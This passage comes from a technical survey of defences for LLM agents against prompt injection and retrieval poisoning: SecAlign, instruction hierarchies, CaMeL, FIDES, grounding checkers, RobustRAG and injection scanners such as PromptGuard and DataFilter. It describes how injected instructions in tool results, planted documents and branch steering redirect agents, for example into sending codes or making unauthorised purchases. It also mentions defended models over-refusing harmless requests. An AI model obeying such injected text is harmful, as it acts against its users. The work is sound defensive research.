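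*SecAlign* (2024) trains the model on pairs of answers. The researchers take an instruction with its data and insert an unrelated instruction into the data. The user might ask for an omelette recipe, for example, while the data also contains a question about yoga. The preferred answer *y*₊ gives the recipe and the rejected answer *y*₋ discusses yoga. For the whole input *x*, training minimises this loss:

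*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it, β is a scaling constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the recipe becomes more likely relative to the yoga answer than it was in the original model.

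SecAlign's developers reported almost no loss of utility, but *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) reports that applying the method to Llama 3.3 70B cut the model's utility on AgentDojo, an agent benchmark, from 59.8% to 6.2%. Attack success fell to zero, but this is weak evidence of security because an agent that completes so few tasks is also unlikely to complete an attacker's. SecAlign's training examples had always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which in AgentDojo was often the user's own request.

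Chen and colleagues therefore put the injection at the start of the data in 45% of the training examples and at the end in another 45%. The remaining 10% imitate a finished answer followed by a new instruction. The original model also wrote both answers in each pair, so that training would change how it responds to injections but not its style. With both changes, attack success on AgentDojo was 1.9%, compared with 14.7% without a defence, and utility was 84.5%. The gain in utility over the undefended model seems peculiar to this version of Llama, which often got stuck in loops or failed to produce a usable tool call. Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, is a better guide to how the defence affects utility, which fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

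Those figures come from fixed attacks. On another benchmark, an attack that used the model's gradients to search for effective wording still succeeded against the defended Llama in 47.1% of cases. Two successors from 2026, SecPO and SecOPD, train against stronger attacks.

The model still has to use text that contains instructions without obeying them. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking models to rephrase commands, and the defended Llama did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original. But the model learns never to follow instructions in external content, which conflicts with a request to "do what the email asks". The method also relies on the agent's software to put each text in the right channel, so it does not protect a user who pastes a hostile article into her own message.

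### Ranking the sources of instructions

The instruction hierarchy gives sources an order of authority instead of dividing them into instructions and data. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in 2024 with system messages at the top, then user messages, then tool results. OpenAI has since put developers between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of role *i*, counting down from the highest:

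*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

The model follows instructions from a lower role only when they don't conflict with those from a higher one. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model refuses a user's request for it.

Taken literally, this rule would let many injections through. In AgentDojo's appointments example, the agent can both answer the user and send the security code, so the sets overlap and the formula allows the attacker's instruction. To block such instructions, the rule needs a further premise, either that tool text has no authority by default, as in OpenAI's Model Spec, or that an unrelated task counts as a conflict. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues used the second premise in training. The model must then judge whether an instruction is related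 to the task, and an attacker can write one that appears related.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple instruction conflicts, such as a banned word or a secret PIN, so that a short program could grade every answer. During training, an attacker model wrote the lower-ranking message, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of agent injections, but only from 88% to 91% on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. The skill evidently transfers from simple conflicts to tool results, though the gain depends heavily on the test. People who could revise their attacks still broke the trained model on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before training.

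The training modestly worsened the model's performance in ordinary use. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 in chat fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for user preference fell from 46% to 40%. A model can also appear to respect the hierarchy by refusing too much. To discourage this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that only looked forbidden. When they left these out, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model refused more harmless requests, and its score on tests of needless refusal dropped from 95.0% to 83.1%. Sandwiching helped the original GPT-5-Mini with little loss of capability. After the training, adding such measures brought small gains at best and reduced capability more.

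Four fixed roles are a coarse ranking for an agent that reads configuration files, skill files and messages from several other agents. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each instruction a numerical privilege, so a single message can contain instructions of different rank. The model must still compare the numbers and apply them. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) builds training pairs from two conflicting text-processing instructions. Programs write the correct answer to each instruction, and swapping the instructions between the system and user roles produces a second pair with the preference reversed. The training set covers only English-language conflicts between system and user instructions.

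Scores on tests of the hierarchy are also weaker evidence about agents than they appear to be. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval, an earlier benchmark that covers tool outputs, gives the model prewritten tool calls, so the model never chooses its own calls in an environment that changes as a result.

### CaMeL and the document for Bob

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between a privileged model and a quarantined one, so that the system doesn't rely on a model to tell instructions from untrusted text. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. It stores its results under names such as "email summary 1", and the privileged model can pass a name to a tool without seeing the content.

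An injection can then no longer determine which tool the agent calls, but it can still change the values passed to that tool. Google DeepMind designed CaMeL, published in 2025, to close this gap. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the system using the example of a user who asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

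CaMeL's privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before anything untrusted has arrived. An interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to every value, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe as a record of the value's sources and permitted readers. A value computed from another inherits its tags. Each tool has a policy, an ordinary Python function that examines the tags and permits or denies the call. Suppose that outsiders can edit the notes and that the policy for sending requires a trusted recipient:

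| Step in the plan | What the tags record | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | The notes are untrusted | Allowed |
| Have the quarantined model extract the document's name and Bob's address | Both values are untrusted, because they come from the notes | Allowed |
| Fetch the document with that name | The document has its own list of permitted readers, and the choice of document depends on the notes | Allowed |
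| Send the document to that address | The recipient is untrusted | Refused, unless the user approves |

The interpreter blocks the last step because of where the address came from. It cannot check whether the address is really Bob's, so it also stops the agent when the address in the notes is correct. If the user's policy already lists the address as trusted, the agent sends the document without asking for confirmation.

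The document's name also came from the notes. An attacker might leave Bob's address alone and replace the document's name, so that Bob receives the wrong file. The recipient check would pass if Bob were a known contact, and the list of readers would stop the file only if Bob had no right to see it.

CaMeL therefore guarantees that injected text cannot add steps to the plan or send data where the policies forbid it, but the quarantined model can still extract the wrong value or write a misleading summary. The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and the policies are correct. Willison is wary of any design that makes users think about security policies. Frequent approval requests may also lead users to consent out of habit, a risk OpenAI warns about.

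In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a paper from a security company, Tallam and Miller (2025) add that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls and that an organisation with hundreds of tools would have to maintain hundreds of policies. They cite a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo and attribute many of the failures to rules that treat all untrusted input as equally risky. They propose letting read-only actions through after a basic check and keeping the full checks for irreversible actions, but they did not test this on agents.

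CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may do a lot of work before a refusal at the final step. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a tool that searches every possible path for a violation. For a plan that sends a direct message, one rule reads:

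**AG**(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted)

**AG** means "on all paths, at every point". A plan that takes Bob's address from untrusted messages breaks this rule, and the checker returns the offending path so the privileged model can try to repair the plan. Because the checker treats the number of loop iterations as unknown, it may reject some safe plans.

### FIDES and its labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft on the same principle (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025), but their agent does not have to decide its whole plan at the start. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which may list the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it was, and only people allowed to read every part may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one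 file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

FIDES shows trusted results to the planning model directly. It puts any result that would make the conversation less trusted into a variable, and the planner sees only the variable's name. Before a tool call runs, ordinary code applies two kinds of rule:

- A consequential action needs a trusted decision and trusted arguments. A looser version for messages requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted text in the body.
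- Data may go only to people whom its label permits to read it.

In Bob's case, FIDES would keep the notes in a variable and have a quarantined model extract the address into a second variable. The planner's decision to send would remain trusted because it followed from the user's request. The address would be untrusted, however, so the call would fail under either version of the rule. If the planner read the notes itself, the whole conversation would become untrusted, and later consequential actions would also fail, even those unrelated to Bob.

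Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows utility without an attack, along with the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on the data the agent finds.

| Workplace | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks | Tasks with data-dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
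| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Average utility across the four workplaces fell from 84% to 50% with FIDES. Checks on an ordinary agent reduced it to 42%, so hiding data in variables recovered some of the loss. Travel was the exception because many of its tools are allowed to run in an untrusted conversation, and the variables there mostly confused GPT-4o. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Current models would probably do better still.

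The ordinary agent suffered 152 successful injections, FIDES without its checks suffered 21, and FIDES with its checks suffered none, meaning that no attack broke the policies. AgentDojo's own program counted three successes in the last case, which Costa and colleagues set aside after inspection. Their corrections across all the agents excluded actions that the policy allowed and attacks that changed only the wording of an answer, so a hotel listing that corrupts a recommendation could still work. They also labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but people who deploy agents have no such list of future attacks.

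Labels do not stop every leak, either. If an agent calls one tool when a diagnosis is positive and another when it is negative, someone who sees only the sequence of calls can infer the diagnosis. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because a rule strict enough to prevent it would forbid too many ordinary actions. FIDES also has to treat everything a model read as something that may have influenced what it wrote. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes newer systems that trace influence more finely, such as Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call.

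### Signed agent cards

Labels are only as reliable as the agent's knowledge of where a text came from. In the A2A protocol, an agent describes itself and its skills to other agents in an AgentCard. Unit 42 recommends that agents present cryptographically signed cards before a session begins. A valid signature confirms the agent's identity, origin and declared capabilities, and leaves a tamper-evident record.

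Signing agent cards would not have prevented the purchase of the ten shares, because the research agent could have presented a valid card and then sent the same instructions. Unit 42 acknowledges that signing does not stop someone from subverting a trusted agent. It also warns that an agent may turn malicious after others trust it, and that a card's description may contain an injection. A signature would only identify the injection's author. Unit 42 expects signing to eliminate impersonation, but this holds only if the receiving agent knows whose signature to expect. Otherwise, an agent with a deceptively similar name could present a valid card of its own.

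In Siu and colleagues' terms, a signature is evidence of source authorization, but it does not determine which decisions the authenticated agent may influence.

### When the next step depends on untrusted text

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would be right whatever the data contained. With *R*(*d*) as the set of correct sequences for data *d*, including the final response, the condition is:

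⋂ *R*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible *d*

Forwarding three emails to a colleague meets this condition, because the agent can pass them on without reading them. The condition is not met if the agent has to check the emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one, because the planner's next step then depends on the emails' contents. That dependence gives an attacker some influence over the step.

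FIDES can narrow this influence. The quarantined model outputs only yes or no to indicate whether there is a meeting request, and the planner receives that single bit. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar. The policy has to make an exception for the untrusted bit and accept untrusted event details. An injection can hardly fit new commands into one bit, but an attacker can still send an email that produces a false meeting. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo test because few of the tasks needed it.

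A yes-or-no answer doesn't help when the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, as many AgentDojo banking tasks do. FIDES deliberately blocks most of these tasks. A strict plan-first agent can't write its plan because the steps are in a file it hasn't read. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who openly accept that their designs prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

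The difficulty is greatest for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because nearly every click depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has a trusted planner write a complete plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it can foresee. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improved smaller open models by up to 19%. Injected instructions could not add a branch to the plan, but a deceptive screen could mislead the model reading it into taking a branch the attacker preferred, such as one leading to a malicious website. The paper calls this branch steering and concludes that preventing it requires additional defences.

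*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the separation instead. Its design lets the model that reads untrusted text also call tools, but labels on what the model has read restrict its later calls. The agent can respond to what it finds, but somebody must still set the limits for each tool.

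## Checking answers against verified sources

An agent that stays on task may still misread a good source or guess when information is missing. Developers look for these errors by comparing each claim in an answer with the passages in the agent's context.

Answers from newer models still need to be checked. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a test by the company Vectara in which models summarise documents. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025.

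### From a list of sources to a verdict

The process begins with a list of permitted sources, such as company filings and reports from two news agencies. When the user asks a question, a search component retrieves relevant passages from those sources and gives each one an identifier. The model writes its answer from the passages and cites an identifier after each statement. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Because the model also generates the citations, a citation may point to a passage that does not support the statement, so a separate checker has to test it.

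The checker first splits the answer into claims. The commercial checker in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* treats each sentence as one claim and skips sentences that assert nothing, such as "Here is what I found." A claim passes only if the passages support all of it. In one of Google's examples, a sentence names two actors but only one of them appeared in the film, so the whole sentence gets no citation. The system then uses the results to score the whole answer, and releases, revises or withholds it.

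Suppose the financial assistant writes five sentences about an invented chipmaker, and a checker estimates the probability that each cited passage supports its claim:

| Claim in the answer | Content of the cited passage | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $12 billion last quarter | The same figure | 0.98 |
| It was $10 billion a year earlier | The same figure | 0.96 |
| The company opened a factory in May | The opening and its date | 0.95 |
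| The finance chief is leaving | An announcement that she will "step down in the autumn" | 0.65 |
| Revenue will double next year | A forecast of growth, with no figure | 0.15 |

If a claim needs a score of 0.6 to count as supported, four of the five claims pass and the answer scores 0.8. An operator who requires at least 0.7 for an answer would release the whole briefing, including the invented forecast, while one who requires 0.9 would withhold it all, including the four good sentences. If the threshold for claims is raised to 0.7, the checker also rejects the sentence about the finance chief, which is correct but paraphrased. The answer's score then falls to 0.6, which is too low for either operator.

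The system could also delete or rewrite the fifth sentence and check the answer again. The service described in Microsoft's *Quickstart* guide to groundedness detection makes such corrections automatically.

In *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) suggests a threshold of 0.7 as a starting point for conversational uses. AWS notes elsewhere that a customer-facing finance application may need a high threshold. Using labelled examples to choose the threshold is more careful. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, a 2026 vendor paper, picked the threshold that worked best on 15,090 responses and then applied it unchanged to 2,700 others.

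The share of supported claims is a crude measure, though. It gives the invented forecast the same weight as the factory opening, although an investor would care far more about the forecast. A report with one false claim out of twenty scores 0.95, which passes even the stricter operator's test. The score also depends on how the claims are divided into sentences. If the assistant had joined its last two claims into one sentence, the same content would have scored 3/4.

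### How a checker decides

Many checkers are models trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text supports or contradicts another. Microsoft trained its detector to label a claim as entailed by the source, refuted by it, or neutral. The claim that the chipmaker's revenue will double is neutral because the passage about the company's growth neither confirms nor contradicts it. Microsoft built the detector because a general language model had missed too many ungrounded claims when asked whether an answer was grounded.

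Training such a model takes many examples of subtle errors. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to create realistic ones through a structured procedure, to teach a small model to check every fact in a claim and combine information from several sentences. With 770 million parameters, the model matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost.

The alternative is a language-model judge, a general model that receives the source, the answer and a definition of groundedness. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), for example, the judge is prompted to give a score from 1 to 5. Judges need no special training but cost more to run, and it isn't clear that they are better. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), MiniCheck scored higher than OpenAI's o3-mini on five datasets, lower on five and the same on one.

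In 2026 several companies released a third kind, which Hobbs and Hinson call decision models. These models answer a closed question with a probability and don't write text.

### How accurate checkers are

The main public test of support checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which the MiniCheck researchers assembled from existing datasets. It now has 29,320 test claims in eleven datasets, each with a human label. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes the task as deciding whether a statement follows logically from a given document. The leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) writes as:

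*BAcc* = ½ ( *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*) + *TN* / (*TN* + *FP*) )

The first fraction is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and the second is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepts every claim scores 50%.

In mid-November 2026 the best published system, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5%, and the next four scored between 78.5% and 79.0%. HalluGuard lists a larger, seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck model at 77.4%, so newer systems have gained only about two points. Some of the remaining error may come from the test itself. According to *FaithLens* (2025), an audit of the original LLM-AggreFact and a second dataset found 9.1% of examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled.

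Hobbs and Hinson reached 79.5% as well, with an engine that puts questions about each part of a claim to two decision models, and to a frontier language model when those two do not both confidently find support. They sell this engine, but they froze it before the test, ran the test once and published every prediction. On a sample of 2,992 claims they compared it with each of its three models alone:

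| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full engine | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The four are close in accuracy but make different mistakes. The decision models accept about a third of the unsupported claims, while the frontier model rejects a fifth of the supported ones. The engine's small lead over the frontier model could be due to chance.

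At the engine's error rates, and if its errors are independent, it would judge all five claims about the chipmaker correctly only about 36% of the time. The same error rates make a larger share of its alarms false when most claims are supported. In RAGTruth, the largest of the eleven datasets, 92% of the claims are supported. The engine caught about 1,150 of the 1,269 unsupported claims but also rejected roughly 2,280 supported ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms were false.

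Checks may be more reliable when both decision models agree. When both confidently found a claim supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, though this settled only a fifth of the claims. Checking each sentence separately also seems to help with long summaries that contain one wrong detail. On a set of news summaries, the engine caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims this way, while decision model A, which read each summary whole, caught 21.

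### Scoring whole answers

The FACTS Grounding benchmark tests the models that write answers. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that the model must answer from the document alone. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the answers. An answer fails if it contains even one ungrounded claim or evades the request. Without the rule against evasion, a model could score well by saying almost nothing.

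Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in December 2025, at 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 at 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. All these models now have successors. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 83.6% on the earlier version of the benchmark, which used different judges, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), so the lower recent scores do not mean that models got worse.

The judges are themselves unreliable. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, and their figures imply the following counts:

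| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |

If the judges made errors at these rates on the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78%. The error rates probably differ between models, but Gemini's score of 74.2% is still weak evidence that a quarter of its answers were ungrounded.

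Rankings also change with the task. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) checks grounding in questions about shopping and gaming, where GPT-5.1 passed 70.8% of the checks and Gemini 3 Pro passed 38.0%. On FACTS Grounding, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher, with 69.0% to GPT-5.1's 50.0%. The two tests may have used different settings, but operators would be wise to measure groundedness on their own documents.

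### Why support is not truth

All of these scores assume the source is correct. If someone plants a document that falsely states the chipmaker's revenue was $20 billion, and the assistant repeats the figure with a citation, the source fully supports the claim. No threshold would block it, and a more accurate checker would be more likely to pass it. If the assistant instead corrected the figure, its answer would probably fail the check, because AWS counts any information that is not in the source as ungrounded.

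*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes research showing that a few false passages in a document collection, or even one, can make a system answer wrongly.

If a developer marks a text only as a grounding source, Amazon's service leaves it out of its other checks, including the one for prompt attacks. This is risky for retrieved web pages, where indirect injections are likely to be. The developer has to add a second mark to the text to include it in those checks.

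Checking claims also does not show whether the user authorised an action. If Unit 42's financial assistant had reported its purchase of ten shares, the trade record would have supported that statement whether or not the user had authorised the purchase.

AWS also scores a response's relevance to the user's question, which comes closer to context grounding. A correct statement about London would be rated irrelevant to a question about Japan's capital. However, the service treats a whole response as relevant if any part of it is, so an answer could start on topic, drift off it, and still be rated relevant.

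### Restricting and authenticating sources

The simplest defense against planted documents is a short list of permitted sources. An attacker who can publish a web page in minutes cannot easily alter a company's filing with a regulator. However, the list also excludes some useful sources, and a permitted site may still contain text from outsiders, such as reader comments or a wiki page that anyone can edit.

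The checker also needs the source of each passage. Google's service lets a developer attach an author or title to each passage. If a passage lists Wikipedia as its author, the service treats a claim that attributes the same fact to the government of Ontario as less well grounded. But the developer supplies these labels, and the service cannot check whether they are correct.

Authentication would make the provenance label harder to fake. A publisher could sign each document cryptographically, and the retrieval system could reject any passage whose signature did not match. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed commercial retrieval and citation services in May 2026 and found that they lacked such authentication. Google's service, for example, could not show whether someone had tampered with a stored document. Even with signing, a publisher could still sign a false statement, as with agent cards.

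### Answering from each passage separately

A system can still limit the influence of planted passages that get through. An ordinary RAG system puts every passage into one prompt, where a single bad one can sway the entire answer. RobustRAG, a system by Xiang and colleagues, divides the passages into groups and has the model answer from each group alone, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. The system then combines the answers.

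With one passage per group and a short list of possible answers, the system can take a majority vote. Let *v*₁ be the votes for the leading answer among the genuine passages, *v*₂ the votes for the runner-up, and *k* the number of planted passages. The planted passages cannot change the result if:

*v*₁ − *v*₂ > *k*

Suppose that five genuine passages remain in the search results for the chipmaker's latest quarterly revenue. Some of them give last year's $10 billion by mistake, and the attacker wants that answer to win:

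| Genuine votes for $12 billion and $10 billion | Planted passages | Final vote | Can they change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 1 | 4 to 2 | No |
| 4 and 1 | 2 | 4 to 3 | No |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 3 to 3 | Possibly, because the vote is tied |
| 3 and 2 | 2 | 3 to 4 | Yes |

The rule holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Larger groups give the model more context for each answer but leave fewer votes. If all the passages go into one group, the system becomes ordinary RAG.

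Free text needs another method because "$12 billion" and "revenue reached $12 billion" would count as different votes. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that appear often enough. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages again. For longer texts, a second version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word when it reads each group of passages separately.

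On one set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever a limited number of planted passages contained. They mostly tested small numbers, such as one passage in ten. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of actual attacks, using either false statements or injected instructions, from over 90% to about 10%. These results come from three older models, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. *PRA-RAG* (2026) extends the idea by drawing several overlapping subsets of three passages from the eight that the search returns and combining the results.

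Voting cannot help if planted passages outnumber the useful genuine ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a human reader could not then find the right answer from the passages alone. Voting also helps little with a fact that only one document contains. A system could fall back on what the model learned in training, as AstuteRAG does. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes AstuteRAG as comparing the passages with the model's own knowledge and looking for conflicts. But the model cannot have learned last quarter's revenue if its training ended before the company announced it.

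The votes also have to be independent. If five websites copy one false press release, a simple count includes it five times. Hobbs and Hinson designed their engine to count evidence with a shared origin only once, but they could not test this on LLM-AggreFact, which supplies a single text for each claim.

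## Scanning incoming text for injected instructions

A web page can support every claim in an agent's answer and still contain an instruction that the agent should not follow. Many developers therefore run a scanner on each tool result or message before the agent reads it. A scanner works with any model and, unlike CaMeL or FIDES, doesn't require developers to redesign the agent.

### From incoming text to a decision

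The simplest scanners search for suspicious phrases. Others use a small classifier trained on examples of attacks and harmless text, or prompt a general-purpose language model to judge the text. Most receive only the incoming text, but some also receive the user's request.

A small classifier can often read only a few hundred words at a time, so software has to split longer text into pieces. BrowseSafe-Guard, a scanner for web pages built by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, uses overlapping windows of 512 tokens. It scores each window and gives the page the highest of these scores:

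*s*(*x*) = max *f*(*w*), taken over all windows *w* of the page *x*

Taking the maximum score across windows keeps a short instruction in a long page from being diluted, as it would be in an average. But each additional window is another chance for a false alarm. If a scanner wrongly flagged one harmless window in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of harmless 50-window pages. Chen and colleagues set their thresholds using whole pages, which takes this into account.

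If the score is above the threshold, the system can block the whole text or strip out the suspicious passage. Blocking is simpler but removes information the user needs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, measured the effect of blocking on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. One crude attack rarely worked even without a defence, and screening the text with the classifier PromptGuard reduced its success rate from 3.2% to 0.2%. However, the share of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task fell from 72.3% to 29.5%, so users lost far more than they gained in security.

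### What PromptGuard recognises

PromptGuard is Meta's family of small classifiers. The second version, from 2025, has models with 22 million and 86 million parameters, which estimate the probability that a text is an attack. Wang and colleagues tested the larger model on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a single tool result contains the injection. The injection contains only the attacker's request in one set of cases, and adds a sentence telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions in the other.

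PromptGuard cut the success rate of attacks with the added override sentence from 38.6% to 0.1%, but barely changed the rate for attacks without it (34.4% to 33.8%). The classifier evidently responded to the override wording rather than the request itself. AgentDojo's two strongest attacks succeeded about 42% of the time without a defence, and PromptGuard reduced this to 25.9% and 35.7%. Its false alarms also lowered utility when there was no attack, from 81.4% to 71.1%.

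### NotInject and trigger words

A classifier that relies on certain words will also flag harmless sentences that contain them. A programmer's question about whether she can ignore a warning in her code may be flagged because many attacks use the word "ignore". In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set, NotInject, to measure this problem and a classifier, first named InjecGuard and now PIGuard, to reduce it.

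To find the trigger words, Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a collection of harmless prompts and in a collection of attacks, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed unsuitable candidates, which left 113 words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The set has 113 sentences for each number of trigger words, or 339 in total. Because all the sentences are harmless, any that a detector flags is a false positive.

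| Scanner | NotInject sentences wrongly flagged | Other harmless texts wrongly flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (2024 version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The first PromptGuard caught nearly every attack, but only because it flagged nearly all text, including harmless text. LlamaGuard3 rarely flagged harmless text but missed many attacks, so a low false-positive rate on NotInject is useful only if the scanner also catches attacks. PIGuard performed nearly as well as GPT-4o and took about 15 milliseconds per text, compared with nearly eight seconds for GPT-4o.

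To make PIGuard less dependent on single words, its developers trained the classifier once, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, added these texts to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks it caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%.

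Li and Liu stress that they did not train PIGuard on NotInject. But they used GPT-4o-mini to write both the additional training texts and the test sentences by building harmless sentences around one to three suspicious words. PIGuard may therefore have partly learned to recognise that kind of sentence, and might do less well on harmless text from other sources.

Some newer guard models make far fewer of these errors. In a September 2026 test, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found no false alarms on NotInject for two models, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma. A third, Granite, still produced more false alarms when sentences contained more trigger words, flagging 1.8% of those with one and 10.6% of those with three.

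NotInject only tests whether a classifier wrongly flags sentences that contain suspicious words but otherwise resemble ordinary prompts. Agents also read documents full of genuine instructions, and even a classifier that ignores trigger words could mistake those instructions for attacks.

### Instructions that belong in the text

Ordinary text often contains instructions, so a scanner that treated every instruction as an attack would make much of it useless to an agent. A maintenance manual consists largely of commands. A support ticket may ask someone to restart a server, and an email may ask its recipient to send a file by Friday. Even a simple web page has buttons and help text that tell the reader what to do.

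Wang and colleagues developed DataFilter, a sanitizer that strips injected instructions and passes on the rest of the text. An early version, which did not receive the user's request, stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, but only by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones. One email in AgentDojo contains a to-do list for the week, and a user who asks about the list needs its items intact.

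The final version reads the user's request *u* together with the incoming text *x* and writes out a clean copy. Training minimises this loss:

*L*(θ) = −log *p*_θ( *x*_clean | *u*, *x* )

Here *p*_θ is the probability that the filter, with parameters θ, assigns to the correct clean copy. The researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B and about 19,000 ordinary requests that came with text. For each request, they made one unchanged example and three with an unrelated instruction inserted into the text. The filter learned to copy harmless text in full and leave out the inserted instruction, whether it was at the start, middle or end.

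Early filters made copying errors. They sometimes removed an injection and then invented a continuation for the remaining text. To discourage this, the researchers cut off some training texts abruptly, so that the correct copy also ended abruptly. They also added a special end marker because the filter sometimes repeated its output endlessly. For structured tool results, software separates the fields, filters each one and reassembles them, so that the filter cannot break the format.

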